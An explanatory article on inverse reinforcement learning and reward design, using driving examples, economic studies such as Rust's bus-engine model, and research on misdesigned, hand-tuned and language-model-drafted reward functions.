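# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a cost function from expert behaviour instead of writing it by hand

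## What is a cost function, and what does it mean to recover one from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, and they note that researchers use the name for both the problem and the class of methods that try to solve it. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies a score and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that make the score high. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the score.

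Much of the practical interest comes from tasks that people do well but struggle to explain. A good driver trades off speed, safety and fuel use on every trip but could hardly say how much weight each one gets, and a self-driving car needs those weights as numbers. If recorded drives contain enough information to infer the weights, nobody has to guess them. Economists and biologists use the same calculation to learn what people or animals are trying to achieve, whether or not a machine ever acts on the answer. Control engineers, who came to the problem decades before machine learning researchers did, call it inverse optimal control.

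### States, actions and costs

When someone drives to work, the *state* at each moment is the car's position and speed, the traffic around it and the colour of the light ahead. The driver is the *agent*, who picks an *action* such as braking or changing lane. A new state follows, partly by chance, since the car in front may or may not brake too. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *trajectory* is one run of states and actions, such as a single drive, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task.

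The standard model that combines these pieces is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost for each state and action. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, so knowing how the car got there doesn't improve the prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and parallel work in economics, also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. Discounting matters for decisions that play out over years but hardly at all for one commute.

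A *cost function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to keep the total low. Much of the literature instead uses a *reward function*, whose total the agent tries to keep high. Reward is minus cost, so a result stated for one holds for the other with the sign reversed. The reward is obvious for some tasks, but not for driving. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a task with an obvious reward, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

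Researchers often build the cost as a weighted sum. A *feature* is a measurable quantity that enters the cost, such as minutes travelled or distance to the next car, and its *weight* is the number that fixes how much one unit of it counts. With features $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$c(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k f_k(s,a).$$

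This is less restrictive than it looks, because anything measurable can be a feature, including the square of another feature. It also makes policies easy to compare. Costs add up along a trajectory, so the average cost of a policy depends only on the average total of each feature that the policy produces. These averages are the policy's *feature expectations*. If $\mu_i(\pi)$ stands for the average total of feature $i$ under policy $\pi$, the average cost is

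$$J(\pi) = w_1 \mu_1(\pi) + \dots + w_k \mu_k(\pi).$$

Two policies with the same feature expectations cost the same, however different they feel from the passenger seat.

### One trip, three plans

The numbers in this example are invented. A driver can make a certain trip in three ways, each a combination of route and speed:

| Plan | Minutes | Crashes per million trips | Fuel (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
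| A | 20 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 24 | 2 | 2.50 |
| C | 32 | 1.5 | 2.20 |

The cost of a plan is

$$\text{cost} = w_t \times \text{minutes} + w_r \times \text{crashes per million} + \text{fuel}.$$

Fuel is already measured in euros, so its weight is 1 and the whole cost comes out in euros. Time costs this driver 0.25 euros a minute, or 15 euros an hour. The remaining weight, $w_r$, is what the driver would pay per trip to have one fewer crash per million trips.

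The *forward problem* is to find the cheapest behaviour given the costs. Suppose $w_r$ is 1. Plan A then costs 12.00 euros, Plan B 10.50 and Plan C 11.70, so the driver should take B. If $w_r$ is 0.1, the cheapest plan is A, at 8.40 euros, and if $w_r$ is 5, it is C, at 17.70. With three plans, this only requires comparing three sums. A real driving task has far too many policies to list, so finding the cheapest one requires reinforcement learning or optimal control, an older, related field of engineering.

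Now turn the problem round. An observer sees the driver take Plan B and does not know $w_r$. With time priced at 0.25 euros a minute, Plan A costs $8.00 + 4w_r$, Plan B costs $8.50 + 2w_r$ and Plan C costs $10.20 + 1.5w_r$. If the driver picked the cheapest plan, B costs no more than A and no more than C:

$$8.50 + 2w_r \le 8.00 + 4w_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_r \ge 0.25$$

$$8.50 + 2w_r \le 10.20 + 1.5w_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_r \le 3.4$$

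By passing up Plan A, the driver travelled four minutes longer, worth 1.00 euro, and saved 0.50 euros on fuel. The driver gave up a net 0.50 euros to avoid two crashes per million trips, so avoiding one crash per million trips must be worth at least 0.25 euros to them, which is the lower bound. By passing up Plan C, the driver saved eight minutes, worth 2.00 euros, spent 0.30 euros more on fuel, and accepted an extra half a crash per million trips. The driver accepted that extra risk for a net gain of 1.70 euros, so the upper bound on the value of avoiding one crash per million trips is 3.40 euros.

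A risk of one crash per million trips means one crash, on average, over a million trips, so the driver acts as if a crash cost between 250,000 and 3.4 million euros. We can infer this range from the driver's behaviour without asking, and most drivers would not have a figure ready if asked.

The same reasoning covers any task whose cost is a weighted sum. The inverse problem is to find weights for which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ satisfies $J(\pi_E) \le J(\pi)$ for every other policy $\pi$. Each alternative policy adds one inequality, so the computation gets harder as the number of alternatives grows. Even a very long list of inequalities can usually be satisfied by more than one set of weights.

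But the inference assumes that the driver chose the plan with the lowest cost, knew the crash rates roughly, and cared only about the three features. If the driver took Plan B for the view over the river, the choice doesn't support the figure of 250,000 euros.

### Copying the driver instead

Behavioural cloning skips the cost altogether. It treats the recorded driving as a list of examples, each pairing a state with the action that the driver took there, and fits a rule that predicts the action from the state. As Rawat and Rust point out, this requires no assumption that the actions were optimal, which is a real advantage over IRL. The drawback shows when conditions change. Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to Plan B. A rule fitted to a driver who always took B goes on taking B. But B now needs 34 minutes, so Plan C beats it on time, crashes and fuel alike, and no positive weights could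 justify it. An observer who has recovered the form of the cost can rule B out at once. Between A and C the matter stays open: A is cheaper if $w_r$ is below 0.88 and C if it is above, and the range of 0.25 to 3.4 includes both cases. The driver's next choice would narrow it. (A cloned rule that had seen many days of varied traffic might learn to switch as well. The two approaches come apart mainly in situations that the recordings don't cover.)

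Economists have long made the same distinction between reduced-form work, which summarises behaviour, and structural work, which infers the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust illustrate the difference with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, with little variation, so there is almost no historical evidence of what people would do under a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the same buyers would respond to other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past purchases could not have supported this conclusion, because nobody had bought a car under that combination of taxes.

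Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the argument for machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which introduced the field's first algorithms. The Gradient's 2018 explainer, *Learning from humans*, quotes their strongest statement of it, that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". The cost is transferable only if its features are the ones the driver responds to. A cost fitted on summer roads with no feature for ice will transfer to winter roads about as badly as a copied policy.

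### Kalman's controllers

The inverse question predates its study in machine learning. In control engineering, a controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, and the cost function it optimises is called a "performance index". In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy, looked for the criterion functions that lead to it, and solved some simple cases.

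A year later, Kalman (1964) gave the problem its classic form in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, where he set out to "find all performance indices" that make a given controller optimal. To get a complete answer, he restricted the setting severely. The system and the controller both follow linear rules that do not change over time, there is one control variable, the controller can measure the whole state, and the cost is quadratic, meaning it grows with the squares of the deviations.

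A simplified version of lane keeping shows how to recover a cost function from behaviour. Let $x$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and let the driver directly choose $u$, the speed at which the car moves sideways. Cost builds up at the rate $qx^2 + u^2$, where the weight $q$ sets how much being off centre matters compared with moving sideways fast. By a standard result, the best rule is $u = -\sqrt{q}\,x$, which steers the car back towards the centre at a speed proportional to its distance. If a driver following this rule returns at half a metre per second for every metre off centre, then $\sqrt{q} = 0.5$ and $q = 0.25$, so being a metre off centre adds cost at the same rate as moving sideways at half a metre per second.

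Not every controller minimises a cost. Kalman proved that, in his restricted setting, a stable controller is optimal if and only if a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) states the condition in more physical terms, saying that feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the system's components. A controller that fails this test may still work, but it does not minimise any quadratic cost of the kind Kalman considered.

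In their report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the idea to people. Engineers at the time often described a human operator as optimising some internal criterion, but didn't say which one. Obermayer and Muckler proposed to assume that the operator does optimise, and then compute the criterion. They tried this on published mathematical models of human operators. Some of the models fitted the theory poorly, while some trends agreed with the hypothesis that people optimise, and they called the data inconclusive.

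### Harold Zurcher's buses

Among these early works, the first detailed recovery of one person's costs came from economics. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for every bus, he could keep the engine and pay running costs that rose with mileage, or install a rebuilt engine and restart from zero mileage. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, took ten years of monthly records on 104 buses and asked which costs would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. He called this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, where the analyst assumes the costs and derives the best replacement schedule.

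Here the state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the actions are keep and replace. The company kept no record of one part of the running cost, the goodwill it lost when a bus broke down with passengers aboard. Rust could not separate this loss from ordinary maintenance costs, so he estimated their total.

A model in which only mileage matters cannot explain Zurcher's decisions. He would have replaced every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also knew things missing from the data, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or the lack of a free service bay. The model treats these as random additions to the cost of each option. Rust then searched for the costs under which the recorded decisions were most probable.

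The estimation produced a ratio. It put the cost of a replacement at 9.76 in the model's own units, which can be converted to dollars only with outside information. The workshop's bills showed that a replacement cost 8,062 dollars on average, so each unit is worth about 826 dollars. Under Rust's simplest cost function, running costs then rise by roughly 2.17 dollars a month for every 5,000 miles on the engine, so an engine at 200,000 miles costs about 87 dollars a month more to run than a fresh one. The bills play the same part here as the fuel price does in the three-plan example.

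The comparison between older and newer buses is perhaps the clearest example of inferring costs from behaviour. When Zurcher replaced an engine, he did so about 57,600 miles earlier on the newer buses than on the 1975 models, although their new engines cost about 25 per cent more. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster. His separate estimates support this, with monthly running costs rising by about $3.91 per 5,000 miles for the newer buses and $1.71 for the 1975 models when both are converted into dollars in the same way.

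Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. A version of the model in which he considered only the current month's costs fitted the data for the 104 buses clearly worse, though for the 1975 buses alone the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053). A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, found some discrepancies in how the original study had processed the data. Correcting them changed the estimates modestly and left the results of these tests essentially unchanged.

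### Russell's question

Machine learning took up the problem when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed it in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). He had several reasons for wanting an answer, including building better robots.

Inverse reinforcement learning also had a scientific motivation. Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, and such a model needs a reward function, which can't be observed directly. A foraging bee, a standard example in this literature, gains nectar but uses time and energy flying to get it. A biologist can list those quantities without knowing how the bee weighs them against each other, and a modeller who assumes the weights has assumed much of what the study was meant to find out. Estimating the reward from behaviour makes it an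 empirical question. The same applies to people, who balance speed, expense and many other things in proportions that researchers can't observe directly.

Russell's practical reason was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from someone who already does it well. If the machine can recover the demonstrator's goal, it can pursue that goal in situations where it has no example to copy. Driving soon became a standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng treated the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, which has the same form as the three-plan cost with its sign reversed. They chose driving because it may be hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade different aims against each other.

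## Why is it hard to write down the cost of driving well?

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they wrote in their 2004 paper that they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They could name things a highway driver cares about, such as a safe following distance, room from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. But they did not know the weights, such as how many metres of following distance are worth one lane change. They noted in a footnote that the goal may be easy to state in English, perhaps as maximising "personal happiness". A learning program, however, needs the goal as a function of the car's position, speed and surroundings.

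Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng wrote in 2004 that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the machine behaved as intended. Their 2017 encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still described the same practice.

To write a cost function for driving, someone has to list every outcome that matters, find a way to measure each one, put the measurements on a common scale and decide how much weight each one gets. The right answers also depend on whose interests count and where the car is.

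### Listing and measuring the outcomes

The three-plan example needed only three features, but a real car needs more. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward might have to cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car, including cyclists and the climate.

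Leaving an outcome out of a reward function amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If the function rewards progress but has no term for passenger comfort, a car can score higher by accelerating and braking hard. Such omissions are common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) identifies nine publications on automated driving with no comfort term and reports that designers consistently left out economic costs such as fuel. It is also easy to count an outcome twice, as when separate penalties for collisions and repair bills both cover the same dented bumper.

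Even collisions, which everyone includes, are hard to measure. The simplest method gives every crash the same penalty, so a scrape in a car park is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty by the damage, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the damage readings available in a simulator aren't available on a real road. For comfort, the main industry standard covers vibration reaching the passenger's spine, which is of little use for deciding how hard to brake.

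Knox and colleagues tried to define three of their eight outcomes precisely and had trouble with all three. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route covered, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. By that measure, a car that always stops exactly halfway has the same average, 0.5, as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would certainly prefer the second car for their own commutes.

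Rewarding only arrival would fix this case, but it would score a drop-off one street short the same as one in the middle of nowhere. The value of a drop-off point depends on what the passenger can do there. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by not arriving than someone who wants a snack, and the car usually can't tell them apart.

Lawfulness is hard to express as a cost, even though the law sets its own penalties. These include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert them to a common unit. They also leave out the harm an offence does to other people. A designer would need the traffic code of every region in a form a machine can use. Even then, a car that weighed penalties against benefits would speed whenever the time saved was worth more than the expected fine, which few people would consider lawful.

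Passenger experience may be the hardest of the three to measure. Many passengers have felt a moment of fear when a driver braked later than they would have, even though the driver had seen the hazard all along, and crash statistics don't record that fear. Surveys could, but people report their experiences with some bias and won't fill in a form after every ride. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking whether passengers book the same service again, which is a way of inferring what people want from what they do.

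### Whose weights, and where?

Even if someone has measured all eight outcomes, the results come in minutes, litres, fines and satisfaction scores, and a weighted sum needs weights that convert them to a common unit. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare different units. A sum may also be the wrong form. If success means arriving *and* not crashing, no amount of progress should make up for a collision, but in a weighted sum, enough progress will outweigh one.

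The weights also depend on whose interests the designer counts. In the three-plan example, $w_r$ was the driver's price for avoiding a crash, but crashes hurt other people too. If a passenger would pay 0.1 euros per trip to have one fewer crash per million trips, Plan A is cheapest. If the other road users would together pay another 0.2 euros for the same reduction, counting them raises $w_r$ to 0.3 and makes Plan B cheapest, at 9.10 euros against 9.20 for Plan A. Manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators and residents could also ask for their interests to be counted, and Knox and colleagues expect the balance between them to differ between vehicles and regions.

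Where the car drives also matters in smaller ways. One of the rewards they examined encourages the car to keep to the right-hand lane when it is free. This measures legal compliance in US states that require it, but only reflects a designer's preference in the others. Many designers also reward a fixed target speed, often the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather. Abouelazm and colleagues found no paper in their review that adapted its reward to the driving context. They propose "reward machines", which divide a task into stages, each with its own reward, and use explicit rules to switch between them. A car could then have separate rewards for merging and for city streets, but someone would still have to write each reward and the switching rules.

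### Hints in place of outcomes

To see what reward functions researchers had written, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They included every paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they wrote to the authors for missing details.

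Thirteen of the 19 clearly used *reward shaping*, and two more arguably did. Reward shaping adds extra rewards, beyond those that measure the outcome, as hints to speed up learning. Much of the value of a drive comes at its end, so a program that learns only from arrivals and crashes gets little feedback along the way. The designers therefore rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping its distance from other vehicles or steering straight, or penalised it for changing lanes.

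These are all usually good habits, but a good driver would break each of them in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Standard textbooks in the field advise designers to reward what they want to achieve rather than how they think the agent should achieve it. Abbeel and Ng's list mixes the two, since it includes driving in the middle lane, which is a means rather than a goal.

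Genuine outcomes can conflict too. Saving fuel, for example, discourages hard acceleration, which occasionally avoids a crash. But if fuel and crashes both have the right weights, any trade-off between them that increases the total reward also makes the drive better overall. With a hint, the car can collect more reward while the drive gets worse. Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars in a racing game did not follow the best trajectories, partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which the reward encouraged.

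Some forms of shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a designer can add a bonus for getting closer to the goal and subtract the same amount for moving away, so that the bonuses cancel. Research on such guarantees goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight mentioned such a guarantee or distinguished the terms that were hints from those that were the real objective. Deciding which terms are hints takes some judgement, because nobody has the true reward for driving to compare them with.

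### A crash or a parked car

A simple check of a reward function is whether it gives a higher total to a car that stays parked than to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, since the tenth was for a task in which collisions could not happen. Seven of the nine gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

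One of the seven rewards, for driving through a roundabout, shows how this happens. It subtracts 10 points for a collision but adds up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, so the car can regain the lost points in about a fifth of a second of driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that a completed drive scores 1,225, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores about 600, and a parked car scores −50 because the reward subtracts points as time passes. A program trained on this reward has reason to avoid crashing, since a crash loses it the second half of the drive, but it has more reason to set off, even if it is certain to crash.

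Passing this check is not enough, since every drive carries some risk. The more useful question is how much risk a reward accepts, and Knox and colleagues answer it with an *indifference test*. Let $G_{\text{success}}$, $G_{\text{parked}}$ and $G_{\text{crash}}$ be the total rewards for completing a trip, staying parked and crashing halfway. At some success rate $p$, driving is worth exactly as much on average as staying parked:

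$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

An invented but reasonable-looking reward function might give 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for a crash. Driving then scores better on average than staying parked as long as the car completes more than ten trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km and the crash comes halfway through one, the break-even point is one crash every 105 km. A commuter who drove 10 km each way at that rate would crash about once a week.

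If the designer would tolerate only one crash per 800,000 km, or one per 80,000 trips, the penalty has to outweigh nearly 80,000 successes at 100 points each, which comes to about 8 million. The penalty of 1,000 was too small by a factor of about 8,000, even though it was ten times the reward for a successful trip. People have little feel for numbers on this scale, which may be why so many published penalties are round figures like 10 or 100.

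Two of the nine published rewards rank a parked car above a crash, and Knox and colleagues applied the indifference test to both. One, for turning at an intersection, gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. The totals are about 0.8 for a success, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. Driving therefore scores as well as waiting with only about five successful turns per crash, or one crash every 110 metres. Under the other, stricter reward, for driving through a crowd, the equivalent rate is one crash per kilometre.

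For comparison, the researchers estimated how far a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per crash, assuming that being drunk raises the age group's ordinary crash rate 37-fold. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable.

The comparison is rough. The two rewards that passed the first check cover manoeuvres of 20 and 40 metres in places where crashes are likely, while the human figures average over all kinds of road and count only crashes reported to the police. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards that failed comes from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Even with these caveats, five successful turns per crash is far from an acceptable standard.

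Designers do have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A program that has just started learning crashes all the time, and if each crash loses it 8 million points, it may learn, correctly, that it scores best by never moving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In the published rewards, however, the low penalty was permanent rather than a temporary aid to training.

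### Tuning until the car behaves

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at these numbers, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched what the car did, changed the weights or the features, and repeated this until they were satisfied. Trial and error is common outside driving research too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

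A reward is hard to tune by hand because the car's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, and the designer can't easily tell which is at fault. Suppose a car trained with a slow algorithm stays at the kerb. The designer cuts the crash penalty until the car moves, but the new penalty only makes up for a weakness in that particular algorithm. A better algorithm or a longer training run removes the weakness, and the car then takes risks that nobody meant to allow because the penalty is still low. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, because the reward fits the conditions under which the designer tuned it and may fail under others.

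Booth and colleagues used a small artificial task to test how much a reward's quality depends on the learning algorithm. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends fed. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents reached. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm itself had a similar effect. One reward worked very well with one algorithm, but agents trained on it with another learned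 almost nothing.

The researchers then gave the same task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, who had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least some layouts of the grid, the best policy under the reward was not the best policy for staying fed. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, by the fairly loose criterion that an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Ninety-seven per cent of the participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

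The participants' comments while working explain many of the failures. Most of them ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. These numbers seem sensible as a description of how pleasant each moment is, but a learning program adds them up over time. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because each step there earns 0.3, while walking to the food risks thirst. The roundabout reward has much the same flaw. A ten-point penalty for a crash seems fair next to a five-point bonus for good speed, but the program can receive the speed bonus ten times a second.

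Most of the participants were students, and they worked on a toy problem for an hour. Professionals with months to work would presumably do better, but they would have to choose far more than four numbers and would have no true score to check them against.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can use it to tune hints that they have kept separate from the real objective. They can also change the reward if watching the car teaches them something about the goal, for example that passengers hate late braking, as long as the change reflects only what they have learned.

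### Pricing everything in money

A more careful way to write rewards might be to express every outcome in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, so that the terms can be added without weights. Governments already price some of these outcomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out a value for judging safety rules and road projects, currently 14.2 million dollars. This value is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept for certain death. For example, 142,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to avoid a danger that would otherwise kill one of them. The department also prices travel time, in its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, partly because safety rules sometimes slow people down.

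Prices like these let us calculate a definite cost for the risk of driving. In the first half of 2026, 1.02 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled (Potter, 2026, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). At $14.2 million a life, the risk of death costs about 14.5 cents a mile, or 90 cents on a 10 km trip.

The same figure gives the missing weight in the three-plan example, if we treat a dollar as a euro. Suppose one crash in 50 kills someone. Counting deaths alone, a crash then costs 284,000 euros, so $w_r$ is 0.284 and Plan B has the lowest cost. Pricing crashes this way also does much better on the indifference test than the published rewards did. If completing a 10 km trip is worth 10 euros more than staying at home, the trip is worth making only if the car averages at least about 284,000 km per crash.

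But if only one crash in 100 is fatal, $w_r$ falls to 0.142 and Plan A wins. Part of the difficulty is now a question of fact rather than values, which is progress because we can measure how often crashes kill from accident records. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's moment of fear, have no official price, and the official prices that do exist are disputed. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance, less than two years old, that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's. Its reasons included weak supporting evidence and the concern that it appeared to be inflating benefits to justify the rules it wanted.

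### Ranking the aims

Another approach avoids exchange rates by ranking the aims, with safety above traffic rules and traffic rules above comfort. In a strict ranking, called a *lexicographic order*, a lower aim matters only when the options tie on every higher one. If avoiding crashes ranks first, this method always selects Plan C from the three plans, even if Plan C takes all day. Staying at home would beat all three if it were an option, because any movement adds some risk.

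Designers therefore add thresholds. In one system that Abouelazm and colleagues describe, the car moves on to the next aim once it has met the current one well enough, as defined by a set level. If two crashes per million trips is good enough, Plans B and C both qualify and B wins on time. If the limit is four, A wins, and if it is 1.5, C does. The threshold determines which plan wins, just as the weight $w_r$ does, and somebody still has to choose it.

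Abouelazm and colleagues prefer *rulebooks*, which rank rules by priority without needing thresholds and judge each possible drive by the rules it breaks. Rulebooks have worked in the planning software of automated cars, including some with only a few critical rules. They suit cases where one rule clearly outranks another, such as when a car must cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. They are less useful when a small breach of an important rule would prevent a large breach of a lesser one, because that choice depends on the size of each breach.

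Hard constraints take some choices out of the reward. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, is a mathematical model that runs on top of a car's planner and keeps the car out of critical situations by calculating the worst-case time to a collision. The reward then only has to rank the manoeuvres that the model allows. This seems the most promising of the hand-written remedies for crashes, since nobody has to choose between a penalty of 8,000 and one of 8 million. But Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning system for driving that used it. It also doesn't settle the trade-offs among speed, comfort and fuel that remain once the car is safe.

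### Rewards drafted by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also used large pretrained models to define the cost. In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) used such models to score how closely a traffic scene matches a phrase. They argued that "drive safely" is a poor target because there are endless ways to drive safely and no single scene shows it, while a collision is much easier to picture. They therefore rewarded the car for being in situations unlike the phrase "a collision is happening". In simulated highway traffic, this generalised better than the methods they compared it with. The approach avoids having to describe good driving, but a score for not colliding covers only one of the eight outcomes.

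More ambitious systems have a language model write the reward as computer code, train an agent on it, and then have the model revise the code based on the results. This automates the engineers' trial and error, and the resulting rewards often beat hand-written ones on robotics benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six of these systems on simulated robots. Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the models mainly adjusted the weights.

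The researchers also tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. For walking and crawling, nine of the 67 trained policies scored above 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small number, but the researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. A faster search finds rewards that are better only by the score used to guide it. Five of the six systems used a benchmark score as feedback, and there is no agreed score for driving well. The sixth system used a model that judged images of the robot at work, and an improved version of that system came second in the researchers' overall ranking. But the original gave less consistent results on some of the harder tasks, which the researchers attributed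 to the difficulty of judging visually whether, for example, a robot has properly bathed a patient.

Describing the goal in more detail does not always help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on three simulated tasks: highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdown rules. Each task had a known true reward, so they could check how closely a drafted reward and the true reward agreed when ranking the same trajectories. When a language model drafted a reward from an extremely detailed description of the true one, the result was often no closer to it than a reward drafted with no description.

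In one alternative to having language models write rewards directly, two models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under a looser one, and infers the weights of the features from judgments about which outcome is better. The resulting rewards agreed with the true ones much better than those the models wrote directly, whether the judgments came from the true reward or from another language model that had read a description of the goals.

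No people took part in these comparisons, and people's answers may be less reliable. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the measure of agreement that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, notes that it can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't match what they believe. But choosing between two outcomes is far easier than naming a weight. A driver who couldn't assign a weight to a crash can still say which of two drives was better, and has usually shown such preferences already by how they drive.

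## What happens when a system optimises the wrong cost?

Suppose the engineer who writes the cost for the three-plan trip leaves out crashes. The cost of a plan is then time plus fuel, which comes to 8.00 euros for Plan A, 8.50 for Plan B and 10.20 for Plan C, so the car takes Plan A. If avoiding one crash per million trips is worth 1 euro, the full cost is 12.00 euros for Plan A and 10.50 for Plan B, so the omission wastes 1.50 euros a trip.

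Suppose the car gets a better planner, which searches more routes and manoeuvres and finds a Plan D. This plan takes 17 minutes, partly because the car overtakes on blind bends, uses 3.20 euros of fuel and leads to 40 crashes per million trips. Plan D has the lowest written cost, at 7.45 euros, but its true cost is 47.45 euros. The loss has grown from 1.50 euros to about 37 euros a trip, although the cost function is unchanged and the planner is better at minimising it.

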